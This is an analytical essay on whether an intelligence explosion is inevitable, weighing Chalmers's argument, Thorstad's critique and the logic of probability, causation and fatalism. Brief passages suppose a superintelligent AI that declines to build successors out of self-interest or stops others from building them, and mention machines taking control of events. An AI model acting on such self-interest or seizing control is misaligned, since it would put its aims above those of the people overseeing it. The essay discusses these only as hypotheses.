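# Is a technological singularity inevitable, and should its probability guide what we do now?

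## What a singularity is, and what it means to call one inevitable

A technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence. People build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one still, and the process repeats until machines are far more intelligent than any human. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell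 them how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations of the passage sometimes omit.

Writers have disagreed ever since about whether such an event is bound to happen. Some of this disagreement is only about words, because "singularity" and "inevitable" can each mean different things.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorts the uses of the word into a loose, a strict and a core sense.

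In the loose sense, a singularity is any period of accelerating technological change whose consequences nobody can predict. The mathematician John von Neumann seems to have meant something like this when, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, he spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a version of the idea in 2005. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) describes Kurzweil's thesis as the claim that computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology will together accelerate until, almost at once, they change what it means to be human.

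Everyday use of the term is looser still. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived and added "Welcome to the singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Two days earlier a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which he said he had found with the company's model Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that there was still no fully self-driving car. Neither the claimed proof nor LeCun's objection bears much on Good's idea of machines that build better machines, which then build better ones again. Even a correct proof is something a machine helped to do once, and machines might be able to build better machines without being able to drive.

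In the strict sense, which comes from mathematics, a singularity means that speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time. Chalmers takes the argument for this from the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never passes 4, so an endless series of doublings fits inside four years. If each new machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level in the same period. Chalmers grants that the known laws of physics rule out an endless series, but he adds that human thought is unlikely to be near the physical limits, which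 leaves a great deal of room for finite growth.

The core sense is Good's mechanism by itself, whether or not the process speeds up in this way or anything goes to infinity. Chalmers adopts this sense, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use the term in much the same way, for a chain of events that leads from human-level AI to systems far more capable than all of humanity. Of the three senses, only this one leaves an interesting question about inevitability, because someone could argue that a singularity in the loose sense happened with the steam engine, and physics appears to forbid one in the strict sense. "Singularity" here therefore means an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which do the same in turn, until they far exceed human intelligence. "Superintelligence" means the result, which by Chalmers's standard is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent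 human as that human is beyond a mouse.

### Four claims that pass for one

Write S for "a singularity happens" and P(S) for its probability, a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). People who call a singularity inevitable may have any of these in mind:

1. It is possible: P(S) is above zero.
2. It is likely: P(S) is high, say above one half.
3. It will happen if nothing prevents it.
4. It will happen whatever anyone does.

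The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether such machines are possible. This claim is weaker than his title suggests. Someone who doesn't know whether a thing can be done shouldn't give it a probability of exactly zero, so Newport's doubt counts against a high probability but is compatible with a low one.

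Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. Chalmers defends the conditional claim that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, went further and called the event an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible.

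If a singularity will happen whatever anyone does, then it is also possible and likely, and it will happen if nothing prevents it. But none of those three claims implies that it will happen whatever anyone does. The mistake that most often tempts people is to infer "it will probably happen" from "it will happen if nothing prevents it". Understanding why this doesn't follow requires the idea of conditional probability.

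The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming that B holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the standard definition, which is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. Suppose a commuter keeps a record of 100 winter mornings. It snowed on 20 of them, and the bus was late on 15 of those 20. The bus was also late on 10 of the 80 mornings without snow. The probability that the bus was late is therefore 25 out of 100, or 25%, but the probability given snow is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Quoting the 75% without mentioning the snow would make the bus seem late much more often than it was.

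The same mistake is easy to make with a singularity. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 95% chance of happening if nothing prevents it, and that there is a 40% chance that nothing does. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%. Someone with these beliefs can sincerely say that a singularity is almost certain if nothing prevents it, while also believing that it probably won't happen.

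### Probable and unavoidable

Calling an event unavoidable is a claim about what actions can change. Ordinary conditional probabilities cannot express this, because they do not distinguish what an action causes from what it is merely a sign of. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that does. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when someone observes that X has the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it.

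*To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on smart homes, uses the example of a heater. Rooms tend to be hot when the heater is running, so a high temperature is evidence that the heater is on. But forcing the temperature to 20 degrees by some outside means doesn't make the heater more likely to be on, whereas setting the heater to high does change the temperature. The correlation in the data doesn't show which of the two can be used to change the other.

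With this notation the strongest of the four claims becomes exact. A singularity is unavoidable if

P(S | do(a)) is close to 1 for every available action a.

Calling a singularity inevitable means that it is all but certain whichever available course people take. The claim is false if even one available course would make a singularity much less likely.

An event can be very probable without being inevitable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world can either keep building more capable machines or keep an agreement not to. If it builds, the chance of a singularity is 95%. If it keeps the agreement, the chance is 5%, because somebody might cheat on a small scale and succeed. Observers who know the people involved think there is a 94% chance that they will build. The overall probability is then 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05, or about 90%. That forecast is correct, but it is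 high mainly because the observers expect people to choose to build. If people kept the agreement instead, the probability, P(S | do(keep the agreement)), would be 5%.

Whether a singularity is inevitable depends on which actions are available, and to whom. Signing an agreement is a different action from keeping one. If half of all such agreements break down and building resumes, the chance of a singularity after signing is the average of 5% and 95%, or 50%, which is neither small nor close to certain. One company that stops on its own while its rivals continue might lower the chance only from 90% to 89%. That company can do almost nothing to prevent a singularity, but all the companies and governments together could avoid one if they are able to coordinate. Vinge's case for inevitability rests on his doubt that they can.

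People in the industry keep these claims separate when they are careful. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". In the same post, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. The two statements are consistent because Wang described a "default path" that the whole industry could leave by acting differently, as in the example above.

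*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) treats inevitability as a narrative that technology's "prophets" push. That is a point about motives, and a claim can serve someone's interests and still be true. There is still a real danger that people who believe no agreement could make a difference will not try to make one, which would raise the chance that they build and, with it, the forecast. The high forecast would then seem to support their belief, but it would not, because the 5% would not have changed.

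The difference between observing and setting also determines how a probability should be used in making a choice. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In an example from the encyclopedia entry on causal models, a woman named Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot detect. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana on the way to work and to give her a migraine. Eating a banana has a value of 1 to her, and a migraine has a value of −20. In the entry's figures, she gets a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12% of the others. If she uses these percentages as the probabilities of a migraine under each choice, eating the banana has an expected value of 1 − 0.65 × 20, or −12, and not eating it has an expected value of −2.4, so she should not eat it.

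Many philosophers think this is bad advice, because bananas do not cause her migraines. If she makes the choice herself, cutting the tie to the deficiency, the chance of a migraine is 26% either way. Eating then comes out at −4.2 and abstaining at −5.2, and the difference is exactly the one unit of pleasure in the banana. (A minority would reach the same answer without the new notation, on the ground that a person who knows she is choosing freely should not treat her choice as a symptom.)

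A truly unavoidable singularity would have no bearing on any decision about whether to have one, however important it was. In the same way, Cheryl's migraine is by far the weightiest thing in her day, but it has no bearing on whether to eat the banana, because she will have the migraine either way. The singularity would still bear on how to prepare, as Vinge allowed when he wrote that people remain free to "establish initial conditions".

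### "Eventually" and "by 2050"

A claim that something is inevitable usually gives no date, unlike most predictions. Quiggin jokes that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. Chalmers collects several dated predictions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021 (he later gave up the estimate), Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers was more cautious. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

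If a predicted date passes without a singularity, the dated prediction is wrong, but no missed date could ever refute the claim that one will happen "eventually", which is a reason to be wary of that claim. The two claims can also have very different probabilities. Suppose, again for illustration, that a singularity has a 1% chance of happening in each year in which it has not happened yet. The chance that it arrives within the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. Over 500 years the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, so a singularity at some time is nearly certain under this assumption.

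That near-certainty depends on the yearly chance staying at 1% for five centuries. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance over all time would be less than 2%. So "given enough time, it must happen" requires a premise beyond arithmetic, that the opportunity stays open and the chance does not dwindle away.

Whether a singularity is avoidable also depends on the period considered. It may be unavoidable in the long run but avoidable within the lifetime of most people now deciding about it, for example, if no available action would prevent it forever but several would delay it past 2050.

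### Determinism does not make choices irrelevant

Determinism, as Uzquiano explains in *Fatalism*, is the view that the state of the world at some past time, together with the laws of nature, determines its future states. If determinism is true, the past had already determined whether there would be a singularity before anyone built a computer. But this does not mean that a singularity will happen, or fail to happen, regardless of what people do.

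The encyclopedia entry on causal models describes a gas grill with three equations. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat cooks to the level of the flame if it is on the grill. With the gas connected, the grill lit and the meat on it, a setting of 3 always gives well-done meat and a setting of 1 always gives rare meat, so P(well done | do(knob = 3)) is 1 and P(well done | do(knob = 1)) is 0. The system is deterministic, and how the meat turns out still depends entirely on the person at the knob. Similarly, if a singularity depends on whether governments keep an agreement, it still depends on that in a deterministic world, because their decision is one of the causes of the result.

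Fatalism sounds similar but is a different doctrine. Philosophers use the word for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. The classic argument for it is that if it was already true in 1900 that a sea battle would take place on 1 January 2100, then nobody could ever prevent the battle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* finds no simple way to infer powerlessness from truth. A man who shaved one morning may well have had the power not to, and if he had used it, "he shaved" would have been false all along. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) notes that fatalism, unlike determinism, makes no reference to causes. The post also treats the cruder idea that human action has no influence on events as plainly false, since, for example, nobody can get divorced without first getting married.

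If the past fixes every choice, then "every available action" means only the action people in fact take, and a singularity, if it comes, was unavoidable in the same sense as everything else that happens. Calling it inevitable in that sense does not distinguish it from any other event. Nor does it help the people who have to decide. They do not yet know which choice the past has fixed for them, and to choose sensibly they still have to compare what would happen if they built with what would happen if they kept the agreement.

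## The argument that a singularity follows if nothing prevents it

The best-known philosophical argument for a singularity concludes only that one will come if nothing prevents it. Chalmers sets it out step by step, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to pick a step and deny it. It has three premises:

1. *Equivalence.* Before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
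2. *Extension.* If there is AI of that kind, then soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. *Amplification.* If there is AI more intelligent than any human, then soon afterwards there will be superintelligence.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades, so a failed prediction for 2030 or 2050 would not refute the argument.

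The conclusion follows from the premises, but small doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A reader who gives the first premise a probability of 80%, and each later one 80% on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion 0.8³, or about 51%. That figure does not yet account for wars, bans or anything else that might prevent a singularity.

### Reaching the human level and passing it

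The main argument for equivalence relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense of a system of parts that interact according to laws, and that people will in time be able to emulate it. He counts an emulation that behaves like an intelligent person as an AI.

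Philosophers and scientists have attacked every step of this argument. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if he is right, engineers could build a device that uses those processes, since they are physical and the argument doesn't require the AI to be an ordinary computer. John Searle holds that a perfect emulation might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that produced superhuman science would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical, which nobody can copy, helps to drive the brain. He sees little evidence for this view but doesn't regard the matter as settled.

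The timing is much less certain than the principle. In a reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers gives what he calls "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He guesses that people will be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows a second century for simulating whatever else inside the brain matters, and a third for the body and its surroundings.

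Another argument for equivalence is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering how hard it was to evolve would live on one of those planets. The fact that it evolved here is therefore poor evidence that it was easy. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would be here to ask the question with or without them. Chalmers still thinks the evolutionary argument is worth taking seriously, but in his reply he rests the premise mainly on emulation.

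That choice makes the extension premise somewhat harder to support, because the premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming and learning algorithms are extendible. Biological reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, because improving it only makes the copy of the brain more accurate. So the route that best supports the first premise gives the least direct support to the second. Chalmers suggests that emulated people running on fast hardware would help to find an extendible method, which is plausible but is an additional assumption. This problem matters less if human-level AI comes from machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, because developers can usually improve a learning algorithm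 or train it for longer.

Someone could still deny the extension premise by claiming that human intelligence is the highest level possible, or the highest that people can build. But it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at that level.

### Why everything turns on proportionality

Amplification is the hardest premise to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. By this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than any its designer could create. The new machine can do the same, and so on.

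Gains of this kind compound. If human intelligence is 1 and each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. If a hundredfold increase is enough for superintelligence (a figure Chalmers uses as an example), the process can stop there, and the thesis doesn't have to hold for every possible machine.

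If the gains shrink, intelligence can keep rising without ever passing a fixed limit. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase that leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this endless series is more intelligent than its designer, but none is as much as 22% more intelligent than a human, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never reaches 1.22.

Intelligence can grow without limit even if each generation's percentage gain is smaller than the last. This happens if the gains are 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, and so on. But reaching 100 times the starting level would take more than 10¹⁹ generations, so for practical purposes this series doesn't lead to a singularity either.

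| Generations | 10% each time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

All of these figures depend on a scale of intelligence on which "10% more" means something. Chalmers admits that the choice of scale can make the thesis true or false. If humans score 100 and superintelligence scores 10,000 on one scale, they score 2 and 4 on a scale that uses the base-10 logarithms of those scores. For the same machines, a hundredfold increase becomes a doubling, and steady 10% gains become percentage gains that shrink. He answers that the scale has to fit ordinary judgements well enough for "far more intelligent than a human" to keep its usual meaning. This is reasonable, but ordinary judgement is a weak guide to whether one machine is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another.

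He also shows that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with that same ability, and other abilities must improve along with it.

He offers little support for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and he cites Alan Turing as an example. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

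After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what goes for designing machines may also go for teaching people. Chalmers turned the remark into a parody of Good's argument. He defines a superteacher as a teacher whom we train to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, and Chalmers suggests two reasons. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain may limit what any pupil can absorb. A machine that designs its successor, by contrast, can give it a different "brain". But the parody still shows that Good's argument depends on the thesis, because it needs a separate reason to think the gains hold up as each designer builds a better one.

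### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the ways in which a singularity might fail to happen into three groups.

- *Structural obstacles* would mean that no ability amplifies itself for long enough. Humans might be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might shrink as in the table.
- *Correlation obstacles* would mean that some ability does explode but brings little else with it. Machines might become astonishing programmers and remain poor at science or at making peace.
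- *Manifestation obstacles* would mean that people or machines have the necessary abilities but don't use them. Chalmers calls the causes of this defeaters.

He divides defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters arise when the people who could build more intelligent machines don't want to, or when somebody who doesn't want the machines built uses law, money or force to stop them.

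The machines themselves might also be unwilling to build more intelligent successors. An AI more intelligent than any human might see that such a successor would threaten its interests, or its designers might have made it reluctant to build one. It might even prevent others from doing so. Chalmers considers the reply that a single machine with a strong wish to create successors would make a singularity inevitable. He thinks this may well be true if that machine comes first, but that any machines built before it may be able to control it.

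He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he finds it "far from obvious" that there will be any. This is his most important judgement about inevitability, because people can choose not to build the machines that would lead to a singularity, whereas a shortage of energy might stop one whatever anyone wanted. Whether competing companies and states could keep to such a choice is a further question.

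### Whether "absent defeaters" empties the conclusion

The condition "if nothing prevents it" can look like a trick, because any event might seem certain to happen under that condition.

Chalmers answers that a defeater, as he defines it, has to prevent intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have, so not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as one. The claim that a pianist will play a certain sonata tonight unless something prevents it is empty, because her not knowing the piece would count as something that prevents it. But if the only exceptions are that she is unwilling or the piano is broken, the claim implies that she is able to play it. In the same way, Chalmers's conclusion implies that people are able to start a process that leads to superintelligence. If gains in intelligence shrink towards a ceiling, people don't have that ability, and his conclusion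 is false even if no war or ban interferes.

This answer works, but the line between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it is less sharp than the pianist example suggests. Suppose that building the tenth generation of machines would take more electricity than the world can generate. We could say that the ninth generation lacks the ability to build the tenth, which would count against the argument, or that it has the ability but not the electricity, which would be a defeater and leave the argument intact. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that resource limits might fall on either side, and he says this won't matter much for his purposes. It would matter to someone testing the argument, because a defender could attribute every failure to a shortage of something.

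The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak for a different reason. He argued that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture develops as well, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. Chalmers replied that this rate adds only 90 points in 300 years. That might make people more intelligent than the most intelligent human today, but by nowhere near as much as that human exceeds a mouse. So the time limit of centuries is an essential part of the conclusion.

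### Limits, and doom arriving first

The AI researcher Drew McDermott (2012), in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, doubted that superintelligence is possible. Chalmers reports two of his arguments. One is that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. This is correct, as the table shows, but it doesn't expose a logical gap in the argument for amplification, which defines each generation as better than the last by at least some fixed amount. McDermott can deny that such generations will keep coming, but that amounts to denying the proportionality thesis, and he needs a reason to think that the gains shrink.

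His other argument is that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agrees, but says he relies on extendible methods only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better. After that, he expects more intelligent machines to find new methods. He adds that speed could make up for much of a shortfall in intelligence. A system that did in one second what took hundreds of brilliant people five years on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, would be far beyond us even if none of its individual thoughts were. That would be enough for most practical purposes, although it would be the same intelligence running faster rather than greater intelligence.

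In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz complained that the argument proves "both too much and too little". He reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, most minds would live inside them, and we would probably be among those minds. By Chalmers's account, Prinz then concludes that our creators are likely to destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them.

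Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that we live in a simulation, but he doubts the last step. Superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards, much as scientists leave a program running overnight. They could also seal the simulations off, and would then have little reason to fear anyone inside. Both sides are guessing how superintelligent beings would behave, and neither guess deserves much weight.

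Prinz also raises a more ordinary worry, that disease, environmental destruction or weapons will wipe us out before a singularity. Chalmers doesn't try to refute this. "Perhaps so, perhaps not," he writes, adding that he is happy with the limited conclusion. This is a fair defence of his argument, since a catastrophe is a defeater by definition. But it leaves open how likely a singularity is, because he gives no probability for the defeaters.

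### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed attack on amplification in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that there is good reason to expect a sustained period of accelerating growth that would then take them orders of magnitude further.

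He argues in part that this is an extraordinary claim, and illustrates this by comparing growth rates. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles within 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Extrapolating this kind of growth has misled people before. In a well-known model from 1960, the world's population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept to its path. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

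The example is a good warning against extending a curve, but it counts more against Bostrom's model, which reaches infinity in a year and a half, than against Chalmers's argument, which allows decades for amplification. At 10% per generation, 49 generations in 30 years would mean a new one about every seven months, which is fast but doesn't require growth to become infinite.

#### Ideas that become harder to find

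Thorstad's next reason is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. He compares this to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars spent on drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold over that period, and the industry kept up the pace only by devoting far more people and money to research.

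Thorstad says machines couldn't escape this difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it. He is right that more intelligent researchers would face the same problem, but progress doesn't have to slow down, because researchers may keep growing in number and ability. A reader commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that there are consistent models in which AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty of the research, so that progress speeds up even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last.

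A calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the first doubling of machine intelligence takes 12 months, each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and machines do all the research, getting twice as much done per month after each doubling. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2, or 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and infinitely many doublings take 48 months in total. If each doubling instead requires three times as much research as the last, the times are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up if each doubling multiplies research output by more than it multiplies the research required for the next one.

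Seen this way, the figures for chips are less discouraging than Thorstad suggests. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort required for each doubling rose eighteenfold, or roughly 14% per doubling. If machines had been doing the research, and each doubling had raised their output by more than 14%, the doublings would have come faster and faster. The researchers were people, who didn't become more intelligent whenever chips improved, and the number of transistors on a chip doesn't measure intelligence. But the eighteenfold fall in productivity is only weak evidence against an explosion until we know how quickly the researchers themselves would improve.

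#### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Bottlenecks are a better objection, because they limit how much the extra researchers can achieve. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. Machine designers might finish their calculations instantly and still have to wait for somebody to mine the materials, build the factory and connect the power. Chip factories already cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

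Thorstad says at one point that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and at another that it would halt an intelligence explosion. The example supports only the first claim. A process that runs at ten times its old speed and no faster can still produce a 10% gain in every generation, and those gains compound. So bottlenecks are a strong argument against superintelligence within days, but a weaker one against it within decades. A hard physical limit, however, could stop the gains altogether. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of resources, but he thinks the foreseeable supply of energy is enough for many generations of machines.

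Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that progress could be very rapid even if AI never enters a loop of improving its own software. Once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, they expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, even if developers stop adding computing power in the near term and algorithms improve more slowly. This doesn't support the amplification premise, because fast progress in medicine or materials isn't a series of ever more intelligent machines. But people could still face a decade of upheaval, a singularity in the loose sense of the word, even if Thorstad is right about the explosion.

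#### More computing power, less than proportional results

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

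Whether progress at chess and Go looks linear or exponential again depends on the scale. Performance is usually given as an Elo rating, which is logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The argument is stronger where the measure isn't logarithmic, and the comparison with transistors remains awkward for anyone who thinks that intelligence simply follows hardware. Chalmers instead regards software as the main bottleneck on the way to human-level AI.

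#### Turing again

Thorstad is most convincing on the Turing example. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Even someone who expects returns to diminish later can accept that they were high then. The example also depends on equating intelligence with the ability to design things, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer. And it isn't clear that the machines he designed could design anything, as the next step would require.

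None of this shows that the proportionality thesis is false. Thorstad accepts that an explosion is physically possible and claims that its defenders haven't met their burden of proof. But he also writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which his arguments don't establish. If nobody has good evidence about how gains in machine intelligence change over many generations, it is sensible to be unsure whether they stay as large. Chalmers had already said that his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it.

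In the forum discussion, a reader asked why growth would have to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would resemble the growth of world population since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader answered that the break comes as soon as humans are no longer the most intelligent agents. The two were partly discussing different events. Machines slightly more intelligent than any human might take control of events, which would matter enormously, but their existence would satisfy only the extension premise. A singularity in Good's sense also requires the gains to continue.

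### What would count as evidence of amplification

The argument depends on how research by machines affects later research by machines, so people could in principle test it by watching AI developers at work. AI's share of the research is the obvious thing to measure, but it can rise a lot while progress speeds up only a little. If AI goes from doing almost none of the work to doing a quarter of it, and does that quarter in no time at all while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets done only a third faster. At a half it gets done twice as fast, and at nine-tenths ten times as fast. These are upper limits, since AI's part takes some time and people have to check it.

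A faster pace of research wouldn't settle the matter either. If a laboratory starts using AI, doubles its speed, and then stays at that speed, it has made a one-time gain without feedback. Amplification requires the better AI that comes out of the faster research to speed up the next round, and the AI from that round to speed up the one after. Developers also tend to hire more people and buy more computers over the same period, so a rising pace might simply reflect rising budgets. Convincing evidence would be a series of improvements, each at least as large as the last and taking no longer to arrive, with human effort and computing power held roughly constant.

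## Whether technology follows a fixed path

Some people infer from the history of technology that a singularity is inevitable. They think that progress speeds up in a regular way, or that inventions appear once the conditions for them exist, whoever is working on them. Chalmers's argument leaves open whether people will choose to stop. If technology follows a fixed path, they won't, or it will make no difference if some do.

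In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) divide those who expect AI to transform society into strong believers, who think the transformation is certain, and weak believers, who think it is likely. They count Vinge, Kurzweil and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, among the strong believers. They count Bostrom among the weak believers because his forecast assumes that present trends in technology will continue and that superintelligence is feasible, and he doesn't take either for granted.

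Even the strong camp, however certain, is only forecasting what people will do. A record of what people have usually invented supports such a forecast, but to show that nobody can prevent or change a technology, we would need to look at cases in which people tried to do so.

### Extrapolated curves

The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and in 1904 he proposed a "law of acceleration" for technology as a whole. He later applied it to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

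Adams reached that date in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909) by assuming that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A mechanical phase from 1600 to 1900 lasts 300 years, so the electric phase after it lasts about 17 and the next about 4, and thought reaches its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasts a century longer, the limit moves to about 2025. But the rule gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase would last 60 months, or five years, instead of 17.

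Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, did something much more careful in the population model that Thorstad cites as a warning. In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. They supposed that the percentage itself rises with the number of people, because people can communicate and so help each other to overcome hazards and produce more. If N is the population and t the date in years, their assumption is

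dN/dt = a₀ N^(1 + 1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The solution has the form N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which goes to infinity at the date t₀. Fitting it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, they got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The formula's typical error was about 7%. It predicts that population will become infinite in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday the 13th. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. With 100 years left, the population doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5. Computing speed follows the same pattern in a singularity in the strict sense.

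The date has now passed. The table compares the formula, worked out for the middle of each year, with United Nations figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

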